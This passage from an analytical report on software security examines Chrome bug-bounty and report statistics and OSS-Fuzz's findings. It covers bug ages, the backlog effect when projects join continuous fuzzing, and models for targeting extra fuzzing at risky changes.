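| 2021 | 333 | Browser and ChromeOS | $3.3 million, of which $3.1 million for the browser |
| 2022 | 470 | Browser (363) and ChromeOS (110), as Google gives them | $4.0 million, of which $3.5 million for the browser |
| 2023 | 359 | Browser | $2.1 million |
| 2024 | 337 | Chrome | $3.4 million |
| 2025 | Not given | Browser | Just over $3.7 million |

In 2021, the one full year that both sources cover, outsiders filed 1,665 reports and Google rewarded 333 of that year's submissions, or about one for every five filed. Duplicates and reports that staff cannot confirm usually earn nothing. Joining the two series would wrongly show outside reports falling from 1,665 in 2021 to 470 in 2022, because the first figure counts reports filed and the second counts reports rewarded.

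The bounty figures alone show little change. Reports about the browser fell 7 per cent, from 363 in 2022 to 337 in 2024. A rule change might account for some of the fall. From Chrome 128, in 2024, Google stopped treating bugs as security bugs if they were covered by MiraclePtr, a protection that makes expired pointers in parts of the browser much harder to exploit.

Payments varied much more than the number of reports. The average per browser report was about $9,600 in 2022, $5,800 in 2023 and $10,100 in 2024. These averages depend on how serious the bugs were and how well the reporters documented them, as well as on how generous the programme was. Google raised its rewards for the most exploitable types of bug in 2022, but the average payment fell the next year.

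Payments across all of Google's bounty programmes rose by more than 40 per cent in 2025, to over $17 million, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Chrome's rose by only about 9 per cent, so most of the growth was in other products. That was the last full year before the AI-driven increase in Chrome bug reports that Chromium described in early 2026 and the reward changes that followed.

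### Why outside reports might have been expected to fall

Outsiders can't find a bug in the released version of Chrome if Google fixed it before release. If fuzzing catches more bugs before release each year, and outsiders keep searching for the same kinds of bugs with the same effort, they should find fewer.

Let $P$ be the number of bugs that outsiders could find in released code if there were no fuzzing, $f$ the fraction of those bugs that fuzzing removes first, and $e$ the fraction of the remainder that outsiders find and report in a year. The number of outside reports is then

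$$R = e(1-f)P.$$

If $e$ and $P$ stay the same, $R$ must fall as $f$ rises. Chromium's $R$ instead grew 2.25-fold between 2012 and 2021. If $f$ went from zero to one half in that time, the product $eP$ must have grown 4.5-fold, through more or better hunting, more bugs, or both. The rise in reports is therefore compatible with very effective fuzzing. But it counts against the expectation that fuzzing alone would reduce outside reports, because other changes more than offset whatever fuzzing removed.

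The timing weakly supports the idea that fuzzing finds bugs outsiders would otherwise report. Internal reports jumped 74 per cent in 2017, while outside reports temporarily levelled off at about 1,000. Internal reports fell by almost half in 2020, and outside reports rose 8 per cent that year and 24 per cent in 2021. Outsiders may have found some of the bugs that Google's tools no longer caught.

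Internal reports rose in five of the years after 2012, and outside reports also rose in four of those, so the two usually moved together. If outsiders were finding bugs that the fuzzers had missed, reports on stable releases should also have increased after 2019. The number of reports labelled as affecting stable releases fell from 860 to 435 by 2021, but so few reports had labels by then that this isn't strong evidence either way.

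### Weak reports

Some of the additional reports might not describe real vulnerabilities. Atefi and colleagues counted the reports at each severity level in each year. Subtracting those counts from the yearly totals leaves 425 reports without a severity rating in 2012 and 1,110 in 2021. This increase is more than half of the growth in all reports.

The yearly data don't show who filed the unrated reports, but outsiders filed 72 per cent of them in the data up to February 2021. If that share held every year, outsiders filed roughly 430 rated reports in 2012, 720 in 2018, 460 in 2019 and 860 in 2021. On this estimate, rated outside reports doubled between 2012 and 2021, but nearly all the growth in outside reports up to 2019 was in unrated ones. The estimate for 2018 is so much higher than the one for 2019 that it is unclear how the number of rated outside reports changed between 2012 and 2021.

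The increase over the whole period is better supported. Even if outsiders filed every unrated report in 2021, they also filed 555 rated ones. For that to be a fall from 2012, they must have filed fewer than 44 per cent of the unrated reports in 2012, which is possible but would be far from their usual share.

Ratings don't reliably show which bugs were exploitable or which reports were worthless. Still, Google has evidently had trouble with speculative reports. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* warns that staff may close a report as "WontFix" if it only infers a possible bug from reading the code. Both tracker studies counted "WontFix" reports as valid.

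### Outsiders' fuzzers on Google's machines

Some of the outside reports came from fuzzing too. Through the Chrome Fuzzer Program, outsiders can have Google run their fuzzers on thousands of its processor cores. They receive the normal reward for each bug, plus a bonus of up to $5,000.

This makes it less clear which bugs count as outside finds. ClusterFuzz runs the fuzzer and files the report, so the reporter's address belongs to Google. According to a reply signed Amy on Chromium's security mailing list, the team treats bugs from its own members' fuzzers as internal, and those from outsiders' fuzzers as external when it considers rewards. Chromium's labelling guide also has a tag, "reward_to-external", for bugs that staff file on an outsider's behalf.

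Atefi and colleagues used this tag when they corrected misleading reporter addresses. Bugs from outsiders' fuzzers should therefore appear in the external column, but some will be in the internal column if staff didn't apply the labels properly.

The external column includes some bugs that continuous fuzzing caught, so it doesn't measure exactly what fuzzing missed. If an outsider's fuzzer running on Google's cluster finds a bug, it counts as an outside report, even if the fuzzer caught it the day after a developer introduced it. The effect may be small, since the 33 vulnerabilities that five such fuzzers found around the end of 2014 equal about 4 per cent of that year's external reports, but neither study gives a yearly count of such vulnerabilities. By November 2024, Google had stopped accepting new fuzzers for the programme, except for libFuzzer targets that contributors add to Chromium's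 own code.

Outsiders can also run free fuzzing tools on their own machines, and one who writes a target for neglected code can find bugs that Google's much larger cluster misses. More public fuzzing could therefore increase the number of outside reports even as Google's fuzzing improves. The tracker studies don't record how outsiders found their bugs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### How the bounty rules steer outsiders

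The bounty rules discourage outsiders from competing with ClusterFuzz on new code. If one of Google's fuzzers finds the same bug within 48 hours of an outsider's report, Google treats the bug as already known and pays nothing. It also pays nothing for a bug in code added less than 48 hours before the report, and it is unlikely to pay if the code is seven days old or less. The rules give fuzzing as the example, on the grounds that Google's own fuzzers have probably found such bugs already.

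Suppose a developer adds a faulty function on Monday and an outsider's fuzzer finds the bug on Wednesday evening. The code is more than 48 hours old, so a reward is possible but unlikely. If ClusterFuzz finds the bug on Thursday, the outsider certainly gets nothing. An outsider who depends on rewards would do better to search code that is weeks or years old.

This could partly explain why outsiders mostly report bugs in stable releases. They may be good at finding bugs in new code but see no point in trying, so the low number of outside reports on development releases is poor evidence that the fuzzers leave few bugs there.

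Under the rules, a report filed shortly after ClusterFuzz finds the same bug stays in the tracker and can count as a valid duplicate, but it is not counted as a rewarded report. Google could therefore reward fewer reports because its fuzzers had become faster, even if outsiders found and filed just as many.

Atefi and colleagues also considered whether outsiders delay reporting a bug until it reaches a stable release. They found that neither browser's policies offered a higher reward for bugs in stable releases. Google has since introduced a higher reward for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, paying up to $20,000 for memory corruption that affects the stable release or older versions. An outsider who waits, however, risks ClusterFuzz or another outsider reporting the bug first.

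### Higher bounties and more code

Outside reports rose from 83 in 2009 to 436 in 2010, after the bounty programme started in January 2010. This is the clearest sign that payment encourages outside reports. Internal reports also tripled that year, so some of the rise probably came from Chrome's own growth and greater attention to its security. If outside reports had grown at the same rate as internal ones, there would have been about 260. The bounty may account for the other 180 or so.

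The more recent figures are harder to interpret because Google restructured its rewards in August 2024. It raised the maximum to $250,000, for a bug that lets an attacker run code outside Chrome's sandbox. A basic report of memory corruption inside the sandbox earns up to $7,000. This gap could reduce the number of reports, because a researcher might spend months turning one bug into a working attack instead of looking for others. Total payments rose from 2023 to 2024 while the number of reports fell slightly, which is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it.

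New code is another plausible cause of the long rise in outside reports. If developers add features faster than fuzzers cover them, $P$ grows and outsiders have more to find. Chromium also reported about 1,700 third-party dependencies in 2026, and outsiders can earn bounties for bugs in them if an attacker can reach the faulty code through Chrome. But neither tracker study measures how much code developers added each year, so the effect of new code can't be separated from that of extra hunting.

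### Do outsiders find different bugs?

Fuzzing could have found most bugs of one kind while outsiders moved to others. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that outsiders reported relatively more bugs in the user interface, while Google's staff reported relatively more in Blink, the engine that lays out web pages, and in Chrome's internal services. Outsiders were also more likely to report errors in checking input or managing resources. These differences remained when only stable releases were counted, so Google's easier access to new code doesn't fully explain them.

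The interface bugs fit the theory well because they rarely cause a crash that a fuzzer could detect. Google offers a separate reward of up to $10,000 for bugs that let a page fake the browser's security information.

Outsiders were still finding many memory errors of the types that fuzzers are built to catch. In the 2021 study, errors at the bounds of a memory buffer were the type most often reported by outsiders, Google's staff and Google's tools alike. Atefi and colleagues found that these were still the most common type in internal reports, at 32.5 per cent, but that errors involving expired pointers had become slightly more common in external ones. AddressSanitizer detects both types.

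A fuzzer can miss such a bug if it never creates the right conditions. For example, a pointer might become invalid only when a user closes a window while a permission request is open. AddressSanitizer would report the error if a test did this, but a target that feeds image files to a decoder never opens a window. In cases like this, outsiders find the same type of fault that fuzzers do, but in places the fuzzers don't reach.

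Data on bug types are also limited, because the researchers took them from CVE records, which most reports lack. In one example in Chromium's labelling guide, a bug gets a CVE because an outsider reported it, so bugs Google finds itself may be less likely to get one. The comparison could therefore miss many bugs that ClusterFuzz found and developers fixed before release.

### A disagreement over severity

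The two studies seem to conflict on who finds the most dangerous bugs. Sivagnanam and colleagues found that the percentage of reports that were critical or high in severity was higher for Google's staff than for outsiders. Atefi and colleagues found more external than internal reports of critical vulnerabilities.

The studies may differ mainly because the 2023 study combines reports from Google's staff with those from its machines. Suppose that 3.5 per cent of the staff's rated reports were critical, 3 per cent of outsiders' and 0.2 per cent of the machines'. These invented rates, applied to the numbers of rated reports in the 2021 study, give 145 critical reports from outsiders and 127 from Google's staff and machines combined. Staff would have the highest rate, as the 2021 study found, but outsiders would file more critical reports than Google, as the 2023 study found. The studies also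 cover different periods, and critical reports are rare (309 in the 2023 study's data), so a few extra reports could change the result.

The two studies conflict less on high severity, the level below critical. Atefi and colleagues found that 45 per cent of external reports were high severity, and their totals imply 50 per cent for all rated reports. External reports were therefore somewhat less likely to be high severity, as the earlier study also found.

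### Rediscovery and the supply of bugs

Duplicates fell from about 20 per cent of all Chromium reports in 2012 to 13 per cent in 2021, even though outsiders filed more than twice as many reports. If outsiders had been running out of bugs, more of them should have been finding the same ones, and the share of duplicates should have risen. This trend is more useful here than the difference between stable and development releases.

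This suggests that the supply of bugs was not close to running out, at least for the kinds people were looking for. It isn't conclusive, because faster fixes would also reduce duplicate reports. Outsiders may also have spread out into more parts of Chrome, which would reduce duplicates even if each part had fewer bugs than before.

Most rediscoveries happen soon after the first report. From a fitted curve, Sivagnanam and colleagues estimate that the chance of a second report is about 2 per cent on the first day and 0.2 per cent on the tenth, if no fix has reached users. Atefi and colleagues interpret this clustering as a sign that a limited number of bugs are easy to find, while others can stay hidden for a long time. Some of the clustering could also come from single events, such as a new tool or published technique leading several people to the same bug in the same week.

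Rediscovery was most common in the part of Chromium that includes the browser's own interface, and among permission problems. Fuzzers find few bugs of these kinds, so much of the overlap is probably between outside reporters. Critical bugs also received more second reports than less serious ones, perhaps because the rewards for them are higher. Rediscovery rates therefore depend on where people choose to look as well as how hard the bugs are to find.

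### Exploited vulnerabilities

Bug reports cover only what people chose to disclose, but users also need protection from people who keep their finds secret. Atefi and colleagues compiled a list of 37 exploited Chromium vulnerabilities, all in stable releases. They started with a catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, then searched the comments on bug reports for similar cases. About 71 per cent of the exploited bugs were high in severity, compared with 45 per cent of all external reports. The most common type was an error at the bounds of a memory buffer, which fuzzers can detect.

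Sivagnanam and colleagues built their looser list of 170 reports by searching the tracker for phrases such as "zero day" and "exploited in the wild", removing 14 false matches by hand, and keeping the valid original reports. Outsiders submitted 92 of the 170. The list may include reports that only mention an attack or warn of one, since more than a quarter of the bugs with a known release channel did not affect stable releases. The shorter list is more reliable evidence about real attacks, but it is too small for detailed comparisons.

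Neither list can show how many attacks fuzzing prevented, because a bug that ClusterFuzz catches before release never reaches ordinary users and so won't appear among the exploited ones. The exploited bugs show, however, that some dangerous ones got past both Google's testing and the outsiders who report bugs.

### The fall in Firefox reports

Outside reports did fall for Firefox, from 282 in 2017 to 88 in 2021, as fuzzing was supposed to make them fall for Chrome. But internal reports on Firefox fell almost as steeply, from 555 to 206, so the drop can't be explained by Mozilla, Firefox's developer, finding more of the bugs itself in those years.

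Both counts could have fallen because earlier testing left fewer bugs to find, because Mozilla and outsiders both searched less, or because more of the recent reports were still hidden from the public. The number of reports alone therefore doesn't show whether the browser became safer.

The Firefox data are also more selective. Atefi and colleagues included a Firefox report only if it, or the original report it duplicated, had one of Mozilla's security keywords. For Chromium, they accepted many reports that staff had never rated. Weak reports could therefore have inflated Chromium's rise without much effect on Firefox. A fair comparison would need the yearly number of rated outside reports on Chromium.

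### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Google already keeps records that could supply much of the missing evidence by showing how old each bug was when someone reported it. Staff following Chromium's labelling guide enter the earliest affected version of Chrome in a field called "Found In", and Google pays outsiders a bonus of $500 to $1,000 for working out which version or change introduced a bug. If new code caused the rise, the extra reports should mostly concern recent changes, whereas a more thorough search of old code by outsiders should have turned up older bugs.

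Google could also ask reporters how they found each bug, and record whether an existing fuzz target could have reached the faulty code. If no target could, the bug points to a gap in coverage. If a target reaches the code but the bug doesn't cause a crash, the problem is detection. If only a rare input causes a crash, more fuzzing time might have found the bug.

Researchers could measure the effect of bounties by comparing the number of reports just before and after a change in rewards. If Google doubled the reward for interface bugs but left the reward for memory errors alone, an increase only in interface reports would suggest that the higher reward caused it. The researchers would need to exclude unconfirmed reports, since higher rewards attract those as well.

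The best test of fuzzing's effect would compare parts of Chrome that gained fuzz targets with similar parts that did not. Suppose each group received 50 outside reports per year before the targets were added, and two years later the fuzzed group receives 30 per year and the other group 75. Total outside reports have risen from 100 to 105 per year. But if the fuzzed parts would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, fuzzing cut their outside reports by 60 per cent, from 75 to 30. The choice of parts matters because developers tend to write targets for code they consider risky, and outsiders may move to the unfuzzed parts once the easy bugs elsewhere are gone.

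## OSS-Fuzz: how many bugs it found and how old they were

Unlike Google's fuzzing of Chrome, which covers one program, OSS-Fuzz covers more than a thousand open-source projects that joined at different times. Most of its bug reports eventually become public, so researchers can see what happens when continuous fuzzing is first applied to existing code and estimate how long each bug had been there.

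### How a project joins

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016. Vumetric's *Google urges open source community to fuzz test code* (2022) describes the service as a response to Heartbleed, a bug that fuzzing could have caught. Google's team argued in *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) that even experienced developers struggle to find such memory errors by reading code. The team already had suitable tools from fuzzing Chrome.

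To join OSS-Fuzz, a project needs a large user base or a critical role in the world's computing infrastructure. Its developers write the fuzz targets and the build instructions. OSS-Fuzz then builds the software, by default once a day, and ClusterFuzz fuzzes it and files bug reports that only the project's members can read at first. A report becomes public 30 days after a fix or 90 days after the bug's discovery, whichever comes first. The 90-day deadline puts pressure on developers to fix the bug, and the 30-day delay gives them time to distribute the fix before attackers can read about it.

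This is extra work for people who often maintain the software in their spare time. Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) offered eligible projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for thorough work, including targets that covered more than 80 per cent of the code.

Google's main early example was FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. OSS-Fuzz found a buffer overflow in FreeType a few hours after the change that caused it, and the maintainer fixed the bug within the day. In 2017 Google wrote that OSS-Fuzz often caught bugs this quickly, "before any users are affected".

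### Google's running totals

The figures below come from Google's two early posts, Vumetric, *Not In My Git Yard* (2026), Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities*, and Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*.

| Date | Vulnerabilities | Bugs | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | | 150 | "Several" |
| May 2017 | 264 (potential) | Over 1,000 in all | 47 |
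| September 2022 | Over 8,000 | 26,000 others | |
| August 2023 | Over 10,000 | | 1,000 |
| November 2024 | Over 11,000 | | |
| May 2025 | Over 13,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

The project page doesn't make clear whether the 50,000 bugs include the 13,000 vulnerabilities. Google's more recent announcement, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), gives only "tens of thousands of bugs".

OSS-Fuzz found about 115 vulnerabilities a month up to September 2022 and about 155 a month from then to May 2025. Over roughly the same period, the number of projects more than doubled, from about 550 in April 2022 to 1,320 in August 2025, so the number of vulnerabilities found per project each month probably fell. OSS-Fuzz had found an average of about 21 bugs in each of its first 47 projects within five months. At that pace, it would have found 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects in about a year.

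### What kinds of bugs these were

Most of the bugs were not serious security faults. Ding and Le Goues classified 23,907 public reports from 316 projects, filed between May 2016 and October 2020. Of these, 52 per cent were faults such as timeouts, memory exhaustion and crashes, which mainly let an attacker make a program unavailable. Another 23 per cent were logic or arithmetic errors that might be exploitable. Memory reads that could leak private data made up 14 per cent. Buffer overflow writes, which can let an attacker take control of the program, made up 2 per cent, or 438 bugs.

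About 13 per cent of the reports described flaky bugs, meaning that the input did not reliably reproduce the crash. Developers left 86 per cent of these unfixed, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Some flaky bugs may not be faults in the software, since a program can time out when the machine running it is busy.

Developers fixed 71 per cent of all 23,907 reported bugs within 90 days of discovery. Nearly all the other reports would have become public under the deadline before the bug was fixed. When Ding and Le Goues collected the data, the unfixed bugs had been open for a median of 437 days. Public reports of unfixed bugs make it easier for attackers to find something to exploit, although many of these bugs were timeouts and memory exhaustion, which developers have less reason to fix urgently.

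Some unfixed bugs also make other bugs harder to find. For example, if a decoder crashes at the same early step on nearly every file, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code after that step. Of the 16,211 bugs that ClusterFuzz checked for this problem, 11 per cent were such "fuzz blockers". Developers took a median of 12 days to fix them, compared with 4 days for other bugs, even though fixing a blocker may expose several more bugs.

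CVE records linked to only 98 of the reports. Security tools that rely on CVEs therefore miss nearly everything OSS-Fuzz finds, including most of the memory corruption bugs.

Discoveries also came in bursts separated by long quiet periods. ClusterFuzz probably strengthens this pattern, because it gives more machine time to targets that are reaching new code. A quiet year is therefore weak evidence that a project has no bugs left.

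### Most of the finds come from C++

*Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) compared 61,444 bugs in 559 projects. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Main language | Projects | Bugs | Bugs per project | Bugs per 100 builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 264 | 47,128 | 179 | 8.0 |
| C | 78 | 5,364 | 69 | 3.8 |
| Rust | 35 | 2,664 | 76 | 5.7 |
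| Go | 74 | 3,180 | 43 | 2.9 |
| Java | 67 | 2,339 | 35 | 3.5 |
| Python | 41 | 769 | 19 | 1.7 |

C++ projects account for 77 per cent of the bugs. Within most languages, a minority of projects produce a large share of the bugs, since the median project yields only about 2 bugs per 100 builds.

Rust is designed to prevent most memory errors before a program runs. Fuzzers still found many bugs in Rust projects, but fewer than 10 per cent of them were vulnerabilities. Counting all bugs would therefore make Rust look more dangerous than counting only vulnerabilities would.

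The comparison leaves out projects with fewer than ten bugs, which make up more than half of those in OSS-Fuzz. Shirai and colleagues suspect that a project with almost no bugs found after a long period has badly configured or shallow fuzz targets. If they are right, some of the projects with the fewest bugs found have barely been fuzzed.

### Five days or 324 days

Published estimates of how long these bugs go unnoticed differ widely. Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days from introduction to detection, while Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix. In the latter study, developers wrote the fix a median of 2 days after detection, so slow repairs don't explain the gap.

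The two teams dated the bugs differently. Ding and Le Goues used ClusterFuzz's own search, which covers only the builds ClusterFuzz has kept. If a project joined OSS-Fuzz last month with a ten-year-old bug, ClusterFuzz has no build from ten years ago to test, so the search cannot find the bug's true age. The 5-day median mainly describes new bugs in code that the fuzz targets already reached.

Keller and colleagues started with 44,102 public issues and used each project's full history to work backwards from the fix. To identify the fix, they searched the range of changes in which ClusterFuzz detected that the crash had stopped, looking for a change that cited the bug's number or altered a function in its stack trace. If they found none and the range contained only one change, they used that one. A program then found the last edit to the affected lines before the fix, which they treated as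 the bug's origin.

This method can date a bug to before ClusterFuzz began testing the project, but its dates can be wrong too. Suppose a developer wrote a function in 2012 that was safe for small images, and another began passing it large ones in 2018. If the fix adds a size check to the old function, the method dates the bug to 2012 instead of 2018. It can also date a bug too late if someone later reformatted the faulty line. It worked for only 8,048 of the issues, or 18 per cent, and that sample probably over-represents bugs with simple, well-labelled fixes.

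Even so, only a very large error could bring 324 days close to 5. In the traced sample, 41 per cent of the bugs had existed for more than a year.

Keller and colleagues compare their result with an earlier study by Li and Paxson, who found a median lifespan of 438 days for security bugs in general. The OSS-Fuzz figure is 303.5 days when calculated the same way, as the median of the project medians. They infer that OSS-Fuzz shortened bug lifespans. The inference is shaky because the two studies cover different projects and different mixes of bugs. Fuzzers may also find kinds of bugs that tend to be found sooner anyway.

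Estimates of the share of OSS-Fuzz bugs that are regressions also vary. Zhu and Böhme, whose work Shirai and colleagues summarise, attributed 77 per cent of about 23,000 bugs to recent changes, while Arya and Chang had put regressions at about 40 per cent. Keller and colleagues' data imply that 53 per cent of the traceable bugs entered the code after the project joined OSS-Fuzz. Different definitions could account for much of this spread. Time in OSS-Fuzz also matters, since Zhu and Böhme found a higher share of regressions in projects that had been enrolled longer.

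### The backlog effect

When a project joins OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzers start on all its existing code, so the early finds include many old bugs that have already reached users. As developers fix these, newly introduced bugs make up a growing share of those that remain.

Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, measured the decline across 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects. A session is the fuzzing that follows one build, so for most projects it amounts to a day. For each session number $i$ they calculated

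$$R_i = \frac{P_i}{F_i},$$

where $F_i$ is the number of projects that reached session $i$ and $P_i$ is the number in which that session found a bug. The rate was 36 per cent for the first session and 20 per cent for the second. It first dropped below 5 per cent at the 26th session, and from then on its median was 2.19 per cent.

At that later rate of 2.19 per cent a day, a project would have about eight sessions a year that find a bug, for as long as it stays in the service. The measure understates the size of the first burst, because a session that finds thirty bugs counts the same as a session that finds one.

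Keller and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the first burst of reports consists of old bugs. In their traced sample, 3,813 of 8,114 bugs (47 per cent) were in the code before OSS-Fuzz filed its first report on the project, and nearly all of those had presumably shipped.

A hypothetical project illustrates how this affects the statistics. When it joins OSS-Fuzz, it has 160 old bugs that its fuzz targets can reach, and each year the fuzzers find half of those that remain. Its developers also add 20 new bugs a year, and the fuzzers find all 20, 18 of them before the next release.

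| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bugs found | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| New bugs found | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total found | 100 | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Pre-release share | 18% | 30% | 45% | 60% |

The total number of bugs found drops by 70 per cent and the share caught before release more than triples, even though developers make as many mistakes as before and the fuzzers are no better at catching new ones. Someone who looked only at the totals might wrongly conclude that the developers had learned to write safer code.

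Real projects behave much like this one. Keller and colleagues fitted a straight line to the number of bugs found in each project over time, and the line sloped downwards in 532 of 562 projects (95 per cent). After they removed the bugs known to predate OSS-Fuzz, it sloped downwards in only 278 of 536 (52 per cent), about what chance would produce. Most of these projects were growing, so a steady number of new bugs could still mean fewer mistakes per line of code. But the steep early decline comes largely from clearing the backlog of old bugs.

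The effect could explain only part of the rise in Chrome's pre-release share. In the invented project, the share rises because the number of late finds falls while the number of early finds stays at 18 a year. In Chrome, the number of labelled reports on stable releases did not fall between 2012 and 2019, and the number on development releases rose tenfold.

A bug's lifespan also determines how many releases contain it. Suppose a project releases every three months and a bug lives for the median 324 days. The bug will be in three releases if a developer introduces it just after a release, and in four if just before one. Half of the bugs that Keller and colleagues traced lived at least 324 days, so on this schedule well under half of them could have been caught before release.

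A new bug that takes five days to detect and five more to fix is much more likely to be fixed before release. If developers introduce such bugs evenly over the 91 days before a release, only those from the last ten days reach users, or about 11 per cent. So Google's claim that it catches bugs before they affect anyone can be right for new bugs in well-covered code, even though a large share of the bugs in its total shipped years ago.

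A project can also have more than one backlog of old bugs, because each new target or search method finds some that earlier ones missed. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage had increased in 52 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21 per cent of those that did not. Some of the increases would have come from newly written code, but coverage also increases when fuzzing reaches old code for the first time.

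The data-transfer tool curl already used fuzzing when its maintainers enrolled it in OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service modelled on OSS-Fuzz that uses AI to search code, in late October 2026. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the first report, on 5 November, listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, of which the service rated 44 low in severity and one medium. It also listed 23 ordinary bugs. A first batch of that size is better evidence of how many flaws had accumulated in curl than of how many mistakes its developers were making that autumn.

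### Did outsiders report fewer vulnerabilities afterwards?

If OSS-Fuzz removes bugs that outsiders would otherwise find, outsiders should report fewer bugs after a project joins. Ding and Le Goues, Keller and colleagues, and Shirai and colleagues all studied what the fuzzers found. None of them compared outside reports before and after a project joined, or between projects that had joined and similar ones that had not.

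In its first five months, OSS-Fuzz found 264 potential vulnerabilities. Google knew of at least one that an independent researcher had also found, but nobody had searched systematically for others. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thinks people with capable AI tools would probably have reported the 45 claimed vulnerabilities separately if the scan had not come first. If he is right, a scan can replace outside reports almost one for one, at least while outsiders have similar tools.

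Keller and colleagues also compared the types of bugs that fuzzers found with the types in each project's CVE records. They matched only 9.2 per cent of the fuzzers' bugs to a CVE of the same type in the same project, and concluded that fuzzing is far from a complete security check. However, most of the fuzzers' bugs aren't vulnerabilities, which lowers the match rate. A project could have five CVEs, all of a type that its fuzzers detect, and still have a low match rate because the fuzzers also reported hundreds of timeouts. The figure doesn't measure the fraction of CVEs that fuzzers could have found, which is what matters for outside reports.

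A proper comparison could match each project that joined OSS-Fuzz in 2018 with one that joined in 2022, choosing pairs with the same language and similar size, age, number of users and past vulnerabilities. Researchers would then compare outside reports from 2018 to 2021, when only one project in each pair was in OSS-Fuzz. Because both projects eventually qualified, they would be more alike than if one had never joined.

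The choice of database would affect the answer. Few of the bugs the fuzzers find receive CVEs, so a project's CVE count mostly reflects other people's discoveries. That suits this question, though the researchers would still have to separate outsiders' reports from the maintainers' own. The Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) automatically publishes security bugs from OSS-Fuzz, so a project's count there can jump when it joins OSS-Fuzz even if outsiders report nothing new. *ARVO* (2026), which describes a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, reports that OSV's records from OSS-Fuzz are also skewed towards projects with fewer dependencies.

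Enrolment itself would be harder to deal with, because it draws attention to a project. Joining marks the software as important, gives outsiders working fuzz targets to run on their own machines, and, after the disclosure deadline, gives them a public list of places where the code has failed. This could increase outside reports and hide a real benefit from fuzzing. Bias can also make fuzzing look more effective than it is. A project that usually gets four outside reports a year might get twelve in one bad year and join OSS-Fuzz as a result. If reports then return to four a year, fuzzing will seem to have cut them by two-thirds.

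One way to separate the effects of attention and fuzzing is to count outside reports of memory errors, which fuzzers detect, separately from reports of faults such as missing permission checks, which they mostly don't. For example, after a group of projects joins OSS-Fuzz, yearly reports of permission faults might rise from 10 to 15 while reports of memory errors fall from 20 to 15. If extra attention alone would have raised both by half, outsiders would have reported 30 memory errors without fuzzing, so fuzzing cut the number by 50 per cent. This would overstate the benefit if outsiders turned to permission faults because memory errors had become scarce. Comparing the same figures for the matched projects would help show how large that shift was.

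### Extra fuzzing on risky days

Catching a bug before release requires finding it soon after someone writes it. Some projects use CIFuzz, a companion tool that builds each change and fuzzes it, typically for ten minutes, according to *Not In My Git Yard*. That is long enough to find shallow bugs, but the median of 5 days in Ding and Le Goues's data suggests that most new bugs take much longer to find.

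In *Raise or Check?*, Kato, Shirai and colleagues (2026) studied 968 vulnerabilities that OSS-Fuzz had found in 15 C and C++ projects. The service found only 16 per cent of them on the day a developer introduced them. Giving every change days of extra fuzzing would take a lot of computing time, so the researchers tried to predict which days need it.

The researchers labelled each of 15,210 project-days by whether it introduced at least one of the vulnerabilities, and 347 days (2.3 per cent) did. They trained a model on 14 projects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each project. The model's inputs described the size and content of the day's changes, the developers' experience, and how much of the code the fuzzers had executed.

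The best model caught 66 per cent of the risky days, but only about 6 in every 100 days it flagged were risky, compared with about 3 in 100 for days picked at random. That many false alarms would be intolerable if a person had to review each one, but here each one only uses computer time.

Kato and colleagues then simulated several rules for how much fuzzing to add on the flagged days. Each rule set a number of extra sessions, where one session is the amount of fuzzing the project usually gets in a day.

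| Rule for extra sessions | Vulnerabilities found, of 968 | Extra sessions per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the number of lines changed | 121 | 92 |
| The median number that past finds needed | 209 | 172 |
| A random number from the middle half of past finds | 278 | 680 |

Of these three rules, the one based on lines changed needed the fewest sessions per vulnerability but found the fewest vulnerabilities. Another rule, which predicted the number of sessions from all of the model's inputs, found fewer vulnerabilities (107) and needed more sessions for each (176). If a session is ten minutes, the default in CIFuzz, 92 sessions come to about 15 hours of fuzzing for each vulnerability found early. The actual processor time may be far higher, and Google doesn't publish how much each project uses.

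The extra sessions were simulated, on the assumption that if OSS-Fuzz took 50 days to find a bug, 50 extra sessions on the day the bug was introduced would have found it. This is a reasonable first guess for a random search, but OSS-Fuzz may have found the bug on day 50 because someone had just improved a fuzz target, in which case extra sessions with the old target would not have exposed it. On the other hand, the simulation is strict in giving no credit for 49 sessions when a bug needed 50. Under these assumptions, even the most generous rule would have found fewer than a third of the vulnerabilities earlier.

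The most useful single input to the model was patch coverage, the share of newly changed lines that the fuzzers had executed. However, in Shirai and colleagues' comparison of languages, bugs took longer to detect in Go and Python projects than in C, C++, Java or Rust projects, even though Go and Python had relatively high patch coverage.

The labels may also make patch coverage look more informative than it is. Kato and colleagues counted a day as risky only if OSS-Fuzz later found a vulnerability from that day. A dangerous change that no fuzz target reaches can therefore count as safe, and a model trained on these labels could direct extra fuzzing to code that the fuzzers already cover well.

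## Vulnerabilities that years of continuous fuzzing missed

OSS-Fuzz records only the bugs its fuzzers find. Evidence about the bugs they miss comes mostly from people who found vulnerabilities in software already under continuous fuzzing and then worked out why the fuzzers had missed them. Sometimes no fuzz target reached the faulty code. In other cases, the fuzzers ran that code regularly but never with an input that exposed the fault.

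### Covered code that still hid a bug

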